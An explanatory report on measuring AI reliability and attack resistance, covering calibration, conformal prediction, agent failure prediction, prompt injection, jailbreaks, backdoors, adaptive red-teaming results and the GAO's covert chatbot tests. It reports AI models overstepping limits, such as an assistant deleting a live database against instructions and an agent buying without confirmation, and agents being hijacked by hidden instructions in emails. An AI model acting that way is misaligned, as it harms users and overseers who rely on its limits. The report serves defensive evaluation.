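The Brier score, which Princeton's table subtracts from 1, reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. C scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. D scores (76 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.95² + 4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2²)/100 = 0.07. A system can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If its true chance of success is p and it states c, its expected score is p(1−p) + (c−p)², which is lowest when c equals p.

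### Declining the uncertain cases

In selective prediction, a system declines every case where its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, D hands over 20 cases, so its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, falls from 100% to 80%. Its error rate on the cases it handles falls from 20% to 5%. C cannot reduce its error rate this way, because any threshold makes it keep every case or decline every case.

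The best threshold depends on the costs of errors and checks. Suppose a wrong refund costs €100, and a person can check a case for €10 and always gets it right. Handing a case over is worthwhile when confidence is below 90%, because the chance of error times €100 then exceeds €10. Under this rule, D costs €200 in checks and €400 in remaining errors per 100 cases. All of C's cases go to a person, which costs €1,000. D is therefore €400 cheaper per 100 cases, although the two systems are equally accurate.

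This calculation needs calibrated confidence because it compares the stated figure with a cost. A deployer who only wants to send the least certain fifth of cases to a person needs discrimination but not calibration.

### A guarantee from past cases

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, good or bad, into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. For example, a hospital could use it to turn a tool's probabilities for several diagnoses into a set that contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

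1. The hospital collects a calibration set of 99 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in the tool's training.
2. For each case it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the tool gave the true diagnosis. A score near 1 means the tool had almost ruled out the truth.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off, or quantile. With n cases and a target of 1−α, the rule is to take the score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
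4. For each new patient, the prediction set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the tool gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 25% and a clot in the lung 10%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score together with the 99 earlier ones. If the new patient resembles the earlier patients, the new score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. "Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases the system handles. The guarantee holds even for a poor tool, but a poor tool produces larger sets.

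The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the hospital calibrates the tool in summer and then uses it in a flu epidemic, the 90% figure no longer holds. Drift also breaks the guarantee, and the output doesn't show when this has happened.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the tool covers 95% of 900 adults but only 45% of 100 children, it covers 900 of the 1,000 patients (855 + 45) and meets a 90% target, yet it fails most of the children. The hospital can calibrate separately for children, but only if it thinks of that group beforehand and has enough cases. Each group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target, and with so few cases the sets are often very large.

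The 90% applies to all sets together, so it may not hold for single-diagnosis sets, which the hospital might decide to act on without review. Suppose half of 1,000 patients get sets that list every diagnosis and the other half get single-diagnosis sets. The sets that list every diagnosis are never wrong, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the other 500, and 20% of the single-diagnosis sets would be wrong.

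Conformal sets suit systems that choose from a list. An agent that writes software or rebooks a passenger has no short list of possible answers, so the probability that the whole task succeeds is more useful.

### Predicting success before the system starts

One way to estimate that probability is to compare what a task demands with what the model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics that grade demands from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The researchers used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then ran 15 models on those questions. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the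 time.

The researchers then trained a statistical predictor for each model to estimate the probability that the model would succeed, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. The table gives each predictor's discrimination, meaning how well it separated successes from failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

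| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Demand levels therefore help most on unfamiliar work, where a deployer most needs help. Calibration also held up well, with an average gap between predicted and actual success of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. But discrimination fell unevenly on new benchmarks, from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the weakness on strong models to a shortage of very hard questions.

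*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the same method, reports that it predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy. That figure appears to be the preprint's discrimination score of 0.88, which measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, not the share of forecasts that were correct. A forecaster who predicted that o1 would succeed on every question would be right 84% of the time but have no discrimination.

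Those tests used questions with a single answer. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory, a method from exam design, to coding agents. Each agent has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. The paper splits ability into one part for the model and another for its scaffold, so it can predict how a new combination of the two will perform. It estimates difficulty from the problem statement, the existing code, the reference solution and the tests.

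*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a discrimination score of 0.841 for this method on new tasks, and 0.786 for a version that uses only the problem statement. The lower score is more relevant to deployers because they have no reference solution when a task arrives.

Even that may overstate how well the method works. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because it took into account which agents were strong. This doesn't help someone who has one agent and wants to know which tasks it will fail. Among tasks in the same benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rankings (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.40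 for familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for new ones. That is enough to sort tasks roughly, using about a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to try each task ten times, but a deployer still needs trial runs for a new kind of work.

### Stated confidence on long tasks

The simplest predictor of failure is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, which is usually too high on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success twice, once from the task and the existing code, and once after seeing the finished change. It could read the code but not run it.

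| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the run | Discrimination before the run | Discrimination after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not make any model better at telling its successes from its failures. It may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model correctly identified the main risk before the run and estimated a 45% chance of success, then raised its estimate to 82% after making a change that turned out to be wrong.

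Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. A deployer with records of past outcomes can fit a curve that converts stated confidence into actual success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average gap between the two from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve doesn't change the order of the cases, so discrimination stays at 0.58 and the deployer still can't tell which changes to reject.

Rabanser and colleagues found much better calibration than this in recent models, but they used different tasks, and calibration does not seem to carry over well from one kind of task to another. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. The models gave lower estimates on the harder of two benchmarks, but their success rates fell by more. A deployer should therefore measure calibration on its own tasks, and again when the work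 gets harder.

Estimates made partway through a run are even less informative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions with a search engine and state their confidence at every step. Final confidence had an average discrimination of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure computed from the models' token probabilities exceeded 0.60. This is probably because agents change course, and low confidence in a line of search means little if the agent is about to abandon it. On one benchmark, 87% of runs explicitly changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run.

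A drop in a model's confidence also doesn't always predict failure. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs, about as much in successes as in failures. Models can also be confident while making a mistake. In long simulated tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), two open-weight models stated a confidence above 84% at the step where they made their first mistake. They often got back on plan afterwards, but fewer than one in ten of those runs then succeeded.

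A predictor may also get a high discrimination score by identifying hard tasks rather than failing runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns each run its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over all 20 runs without using any information specific to a run. Within either task it scores 0.50, because it gives all ten runs the same number.

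In the benchmarks they examined, more than 99.9% of the success–failure pairs behind such scores came from different tasks or different models. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early warning systems scored between 0.50 and 0.55. For some weaker agents, scores rose later in the run, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns. Li and colleagues also pooled different questions, so part of their 0.85 may reflect differences in question difficulty.

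Training can make a model better at predicting its own failures, at least in small models. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for giving a confidence estimate at each step that matched the eventual outcome. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The trained agent's confidence estimates indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but still did not reliably distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

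### What to do when failure looks likely

This evidence favours making decisions before and after a run. Beforehand, operators can use an estimate of difficulty to send the task to a stronger model or a person. Afterwards, final confidence can help them decide whether to accept the result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and solved more tasks by choosing which to attempt than by stopping runs that looked likely to fail. Stopping early helped only when the monitor's discrimination within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what existing monitors achieve. They also cite an experiment by Vasudev and colleagues in which a monitor that predicted failure well in tests lowered the success rate in use, because it interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

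Handing over to a person works when the case can wait and someone qualified is available. The person needs to know what the system has already done. If an agent rebooking a passenger cancels the old flight and hands over before booking the new one, it leaves a worse problem than it was given. Pan and colleagues list late escalation among the ways an agent can fail even though its individual outputs look plausible.

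If a decision can't wait, simpler rules may be better. A ward whose sepsis tool is offline can go back to a fixed checklist of vital signs. The rules will usually be less accurate than the tool, so the hospital should also measure their error rate, using the cases they will be applied to. If the tool passes on only the cases that are difficult for it, the rules' average error rate across all patients will be too low an estimate.

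Stopping suits work in which doing nothing is safe. A refund can stay pending overnight. A silent sepsis tool is dangerous, because staff can mistake the absence of an alarm for a healthy patient, so it must announce that it has stopped. Stopping also needs a limit that the agent can't talk itself out of, such as a maximum number of retries. (Withdrawing a whole system, rather than ending one task, is a separate decision.)

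A deployer can undo only some of an agent's actions. It can restore a changed booking from a saved record, but it can't unsend an email. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Recovering from such an error requires a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. Irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without obtaining the required confirmation. Instructing an agent to ask first is evidently not enough, and Pan and colleagues recommend separate software gates that the agent cannot waive.

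Starting again is sometimes a fifth option. Li and colleagues found that restarting a research task when final confidence was low worked better than intervening midway. Like majority voting, this helps only with failures that vary from run to run. The failed run must also have changed nothing outside the system. If it has already issued a refund, for example, another attempt may issue a second one.

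### What reviewers catch

Any calculation that treats hand-over as the safe option depends on the person getting the case right. But people often defer to a machine's suggestion, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

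This experiment used an imitation system and did not test cases that a system had marked as doubtful, which might make reviewers more alert. In the earlier example, 16 of the 20 cases that D hands over are wrong, so a reviewer soon learns to expect errors, whereas a reviewer who checks all 100 cases encounters an error in only one in five. But showing reviewers the system's answer at all may be a mistake, and asking for their independent judgement first is a sensible precaution where time allows.

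In the refund example, if the reviewer catches only half of the 16 errors that D passes on, the cost per 100 cases rises from €600 to €1,400. The reviewer never sees the four errors that D made at 95% confidence.

A second AI model is a cheaper reviewer, but the evidence for it is weak. In the programming experiment, reviewing agents estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 72% of the changes that failed. Instructing them to look for bugs reduced that share to 45% and roughly doubled the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered all estimates by about the same amount. Asking models from three companies did not help much either. Before the run, the models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

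A higher error rate can be acceptable in a reviewed assistant than in an unattended agent, because the reviewer catches some of the errors. The rate of uncaught errors is the system's error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. If a coding assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches nine errors in ten, 1% of its suggestions are uncaught errors. An unattended agent would need 99% accuracy to do as well. If the user catches only one error in five, 8% of suggestions are uncaught errors, and the review provides little protection.

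Reviewers are likely to catch a large share of errors when checking is much easier than doing the work, as with code that comes with good tests, but a small share when a proper check means repeating the work, as with a long research report. Pan and colleagues cite a case with no reviewer, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

Errors in unattended work also accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no one corrects mistakes, a 20-step task finishes without error only 82% of the time. A person who approves each step can stop the task at the first error, before later steps build on it.

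## Testing resistance to attack

A tester can estimate the average rate of accidental failures from a sample of ordinary tasks. An attacker looks for the inputs most likely to make the system fail and can try again after each failed attempt, so a system that is reliable in ordinary use may still be easy to attack.

### How the attacks work

Some poisoning of training data or ready-made components makes the system worse at everything, which ordinary testing should reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, and ordinary test cases don't contain it. Poisoning can also take little effort. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes an imbalance in effort in which the attacker has to add only a few hundred malicious documents.

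The alteration in an adversarial example is often too slight for a person to notice. A doctor might see no difference between a photograph of a malignant mole and an altered copy that the model classifies as harmless.

A confidentiality attack may reveal patients' records from a model trained on them, or whether a particular person's record was in the training data. With enough queries, an attacker can also train a copy of the system on its answers, then practise other attacks on the copy without the provider noticing.

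Language models and the agents built on them are also vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks. Google DeepMind (2025) illustrates prompt injection with an assistant that summarises a user's emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to share private data. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the model's safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the developer's intentions, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's and usually harm particular people, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

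Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026). The centre thinks defenders can at best make it less likely or less harmful.

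### What a threat model fixes

Calling a system "secure" is meaningful only if testers specify the attacker. They do this in a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of attempts.

The attacker's goal determines which attacks count as successful. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, describes a competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. If the organisers had counted every harmful action, the success rate would have been the same or higher.

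The methods an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, as anyone can when the parameters are public. At the middle level, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and the probabilities it gave them. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text, as a customer using a chatbot does.

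An attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the result. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this check and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails.

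The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on how the system is deployed. The provider of a refund agent can block an account after a few suspicious messages, but it can't stop anyone from practising on a downloaded model.

### One attempt and a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1−p)^n. At p = 1%, that is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. This is the same measure as pass@k, applied to attacks, since an attacker needs only one success.

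Real attack attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises the chance of success on later attempts. But targets also differ, which makes repeated attempts on the same target less likely to succeed than independence would predict. Suppose an agent handles 100 kinds of task, and attacks always succeed on one kind but never on the other 99. A single attempt on a random task has a 1% chance of success. Making 100 attempts on that same task still gives only a 1% chance of at least one success, because repetition doesn't help against an immune task.

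Published figures allow a rough check. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other two rows come from a different benchmark, with results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

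| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row, repeated attempts multiplied the success rate by seven to thirteen, but this was less than the formula predicts, so some targets must have been much harder than others. A single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker can do, and the formula doesn't correct it well. Testers have to measure success at the relevant number of attempts.

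Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 50,000 people whose assistants have a 0.2% failure rate, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 100, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Attackers can also persist over the course of a conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or approach it gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. For Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so testers can't infer one rate from the other. Cisco calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but many,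 such as attempts to talk a model out of a refusal, are jailbreaks by the definition above. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations in total, or roughly 100 per model if it divided them evenly, which would give GPT-5.4's 24.7% a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to run it against a stored collection of known attacks. But the defence's designers have usually seen those attacks, or similar ones, and built it to stop them, whereas a real attacker designs the attack after seeing the defence.

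Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences of four kinds: special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. The automated methods proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attack. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

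Original tests of most of the defences found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. For two defences that relied on instructions, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

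On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the efforts of 500 competitors, and one person with limited time would be a weaker attacker.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A deployer may reasonably care about the effort. A filter that stops opportunists and takes everyone else a day to break has some value, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the deployer can't treat the originally reported near-zero attack success rates as evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

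Developers have since automated more of this testing. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red whose attacks succeeded more often than those of human testers, and training GPT-5.6 against these attacks substantially reduced successful prompt injections. However, on the benchmark quoted in *Schneier on Security*, 20.0% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against the most capable version of GPT-5.6, compared with 20.8% against its predecessor. The two results are compatible if the training mainly protected the model against attacks like GPT-Red's.

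A small experiment suggests that training a model on more successful attacks does not always make it more resistant. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH attacked the same small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the first tool found 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks they had picked as weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection had 19 tasks hijacked, and the other had 11. A gap of eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the team's four set-ups. The researchers' explanation is that once a tool finds a working trick, it keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may contain only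 a few ideas.

### What a proof would guarantee

Testing with attacks cannot prove that a defence is secure, because a new attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the system's answer, whether the attack is known or new.

The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. The system makes thousands of copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If noise of strength σ leaves the top answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with p_B, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

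R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each pixel value treated as a coordinate from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. The intuition is that a small alteration disappears in the much larger noise, so it can shift the vote only slightly, and a clear majority survives.

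A distance of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by less than half a brightness level on a 256-level scale. A provider can enlarge the protected zone by adding more noise, but the classifier then makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The guarantee also has a small, known chance of being wrong because p_A and p_B are estimated from samples.

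This method is poorly suited to large language systems. Running a large model thousands of times for each answer would be too expensive for most uses, and an agent's output is a sequence of actions with no obvious "most common answer". The more basic obstacle is that a proof must assume a limit on what the attacker may change. For an image, "too small to notice" is a sensible limit. But a prompt injection can be a whole paragraph in an email written entirely by the attacker, so a guarantee against two or three altered words would not cover it.

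Firm guarantees for agents are easier to get from the software around the model than from the model itself. An assistant that has no means of sending email cannot leak data by email, even if an attacker persuades the model to try, but it also cannot send email for its user.

### Competitions, system cards and a tracker

Without proofs that a system resists attack, the best evidence comes from many people trying hard to break it. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran an Agent Red-Teaming Challenge in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break rules, such as those on data access and payments, across 44 scenarios. If spread evenly, that is about 1,900 attempts for each combination of agent and scenario. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, which dates the results to May 2025, the challenge was the largest public evaluation of its kind to that date.

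In Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, more than 60,000 attempted attacks on AI agents succeeded, or about 3%. The paper gives the attack success rate as 100%, because participants eventually broke every agent. Both figures are correct, so a vendor could quote 3% while a critic quotes 100%. The paper also found that 15% to 50% of attacks that worked on one model worked on others. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a model that allows unlimited attempts and then use it on one that allows very few.

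In Gray Swan's later competition, which required concealment, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers also publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported attack success rates at 15 attempts of 2.0% for its Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent figures would be useful because Anthropic published this comparison and its own model scored best.

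Gray Swan began to supply evaluations in December 2026 through its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which allows 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Two models with publicly available parameters were compromised far more often. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at 94.3%. Gray Swan says that it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, but the partnership doesn't appear to have led to a favourable score, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

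Google may have caught up with Anthropic in five months, but the two sets of figures aren't enough to establish this. Although both tests used the same number of attempts, the rate also depends on the scenarios and the strength of the attacks.

Safeguards can also make a large difference to the attack success rate, but iAfrica and Schneier on Security quote rates without the safeguard settings. The rate in the title of VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* describes the agent without its full protection. According to the article, developers' figures can also measure entirely different things. One was a score against known attacks on a single type of input, and another was the success rate per attempt of an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 describe stronger resistance but give no figure.

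Cisco tested base models, without the protections a finished product would add. In those tests, switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode alone cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A deployer therefore needs the figure for the configuration it will run.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the four most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb attack with mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid (MeriTalk, 2026). It ran one test per chatbot. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

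The investigators faced the same safeguards as any customer. All four chatbots showed some resistance by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from every chatbot in under 12 hours. The GAO's report, released on 18 November 2026, withholds the methods and doesn't reveal which chatbot produced which result.

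The GAO checked the plans through outside experts and site visits and judged them "largely viable". The plans also contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled. The investigators had also added outside research and their own experience to the plans.

Anthropic objected that the tests covered a single point in time and included too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed that they did not support comparisons between the platforms. Even if testers had only a 47% chance of breaking any given chatbot within 12 hours, they would break all four about one time in twenty. The tests show that each product's safeguards could be bypassed, which is a serious finding, but they do not show how often an attempt would succeed or which company's safeguards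 were better.

Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots gave the investigators anything that an ordinary internet search would not. The GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. This objection is the stronger one, because without a group using only a search engine, nobody can say how much danger the chatbots added. The safeguards still failed, however, because they were meant to withhold the information and did not.

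OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and reported more refusals and safer answers. The GAO did not verify this result. Even if it is accurate, the test used fixed attacks that the investigators had written for an older model and would have adapted to the new one. Google likewise said that the GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it had since strengthened its protections.

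One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

### What a test report has to state

An attack success rate is usable only if the reader can reconstruct the threat model and the system behind it. At a minimum, the report should state:

- what counted as a success, and whether a person or another model judged it;
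- what the attacker knew about the defence and could see of the system;
- how many attempts the attacker had per target, and whether later attempts could build on earlier ones;
- the exact version of the system and the safeguards that were on;
- how many targets there were and how the testers chose them;
- who ran the test and who paid for it.

The choice of targets can completely change a test result, so a single figure can mislead. The Waterloo team also built its own defence. Off-the-shelf attacks on a public set of everyday tasks got through it less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded against as many as 10% of the 40 known weak spots.

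A report also needs to state how often the system still completes its tasks while under attack, since an agent can block every attack by refusing every request. In the same experiments, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more attacks than the team's own defence, but the agent using it finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter discarded whole documents along with the injections. Cisco suggests also reporting a separate success rate for each attack strategy, which would also show whether thousands of attacks use only a few strategies.

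The draft European cybersecurity standard from CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282, covers much of this. It has separate headings for choosing the relevant attacks and for designing and carrying out the test. Other headings cover the events in a system's life that trigger testing, the documentation of tests, and the content of the instructions for use. CEN and CENELEC also promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its purpose. The draft has a heading for attacker knowledge but none for the number of attempts. A provider that tests with one attempt per target and another that allows a hundred could therefore both report a rate under the same headings, unless the clause on test design requires them to state the number.

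## How outside experts test cybersecurity before release

An engagement is a piece of testing with an agreed purpose, scope and end date. It can examine how well a product resists attack or how well a model can attack other systems, and both kinds go through the same stages. Before any attack begins, testers and developers settle most of what the test report has to state.

### Agreeing on the test

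Outside experts start with a claim that a test could prove wrong. The vendor of a sepsis tool might claim that no outsider can read patient records or silence an alarm. The developer of a general-purpose model might claim that it can't break into a well-defended network by itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Testers still have to decide what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many".

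The scope lists the systems that testers may attack, the methods they may use and the dates. It also gives them legal permission, which they need because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in most countries (in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990). A vendor can give permission only for systems it controls. If its sepsis tool sends text to a language model on another company's servers, the vendor can't authorise attacks on those servers. The agreement should also name someone to call if the test disrupts a live service, and specify what the testers do with any patient data they see.

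Testing a model's ability to attack avoids most of these problems if the testers own the target network. They can authorize attacks only on that network, so they have to make sure the model can't leave it.

Next, the parties agree on which version the testers get, for how long, and with which safeguards. In a product test the safeguards stay on, because the testers are examining them too. In a capability test they are usually off, because otherwise testers can't distinguish a model that is unable to carry out an attack from one that refuses to.

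Before starting, the testers isolate the test environment from everything outside the test's scope. For a hospital tool, this can mean using a separate copy filled with invented patient records. For an agent, it means blocking every network connection the test doesn't need, issuing credentials that work nowhere else, and ensuring that a person or program can stop a run in progress.

### From a finding to a release

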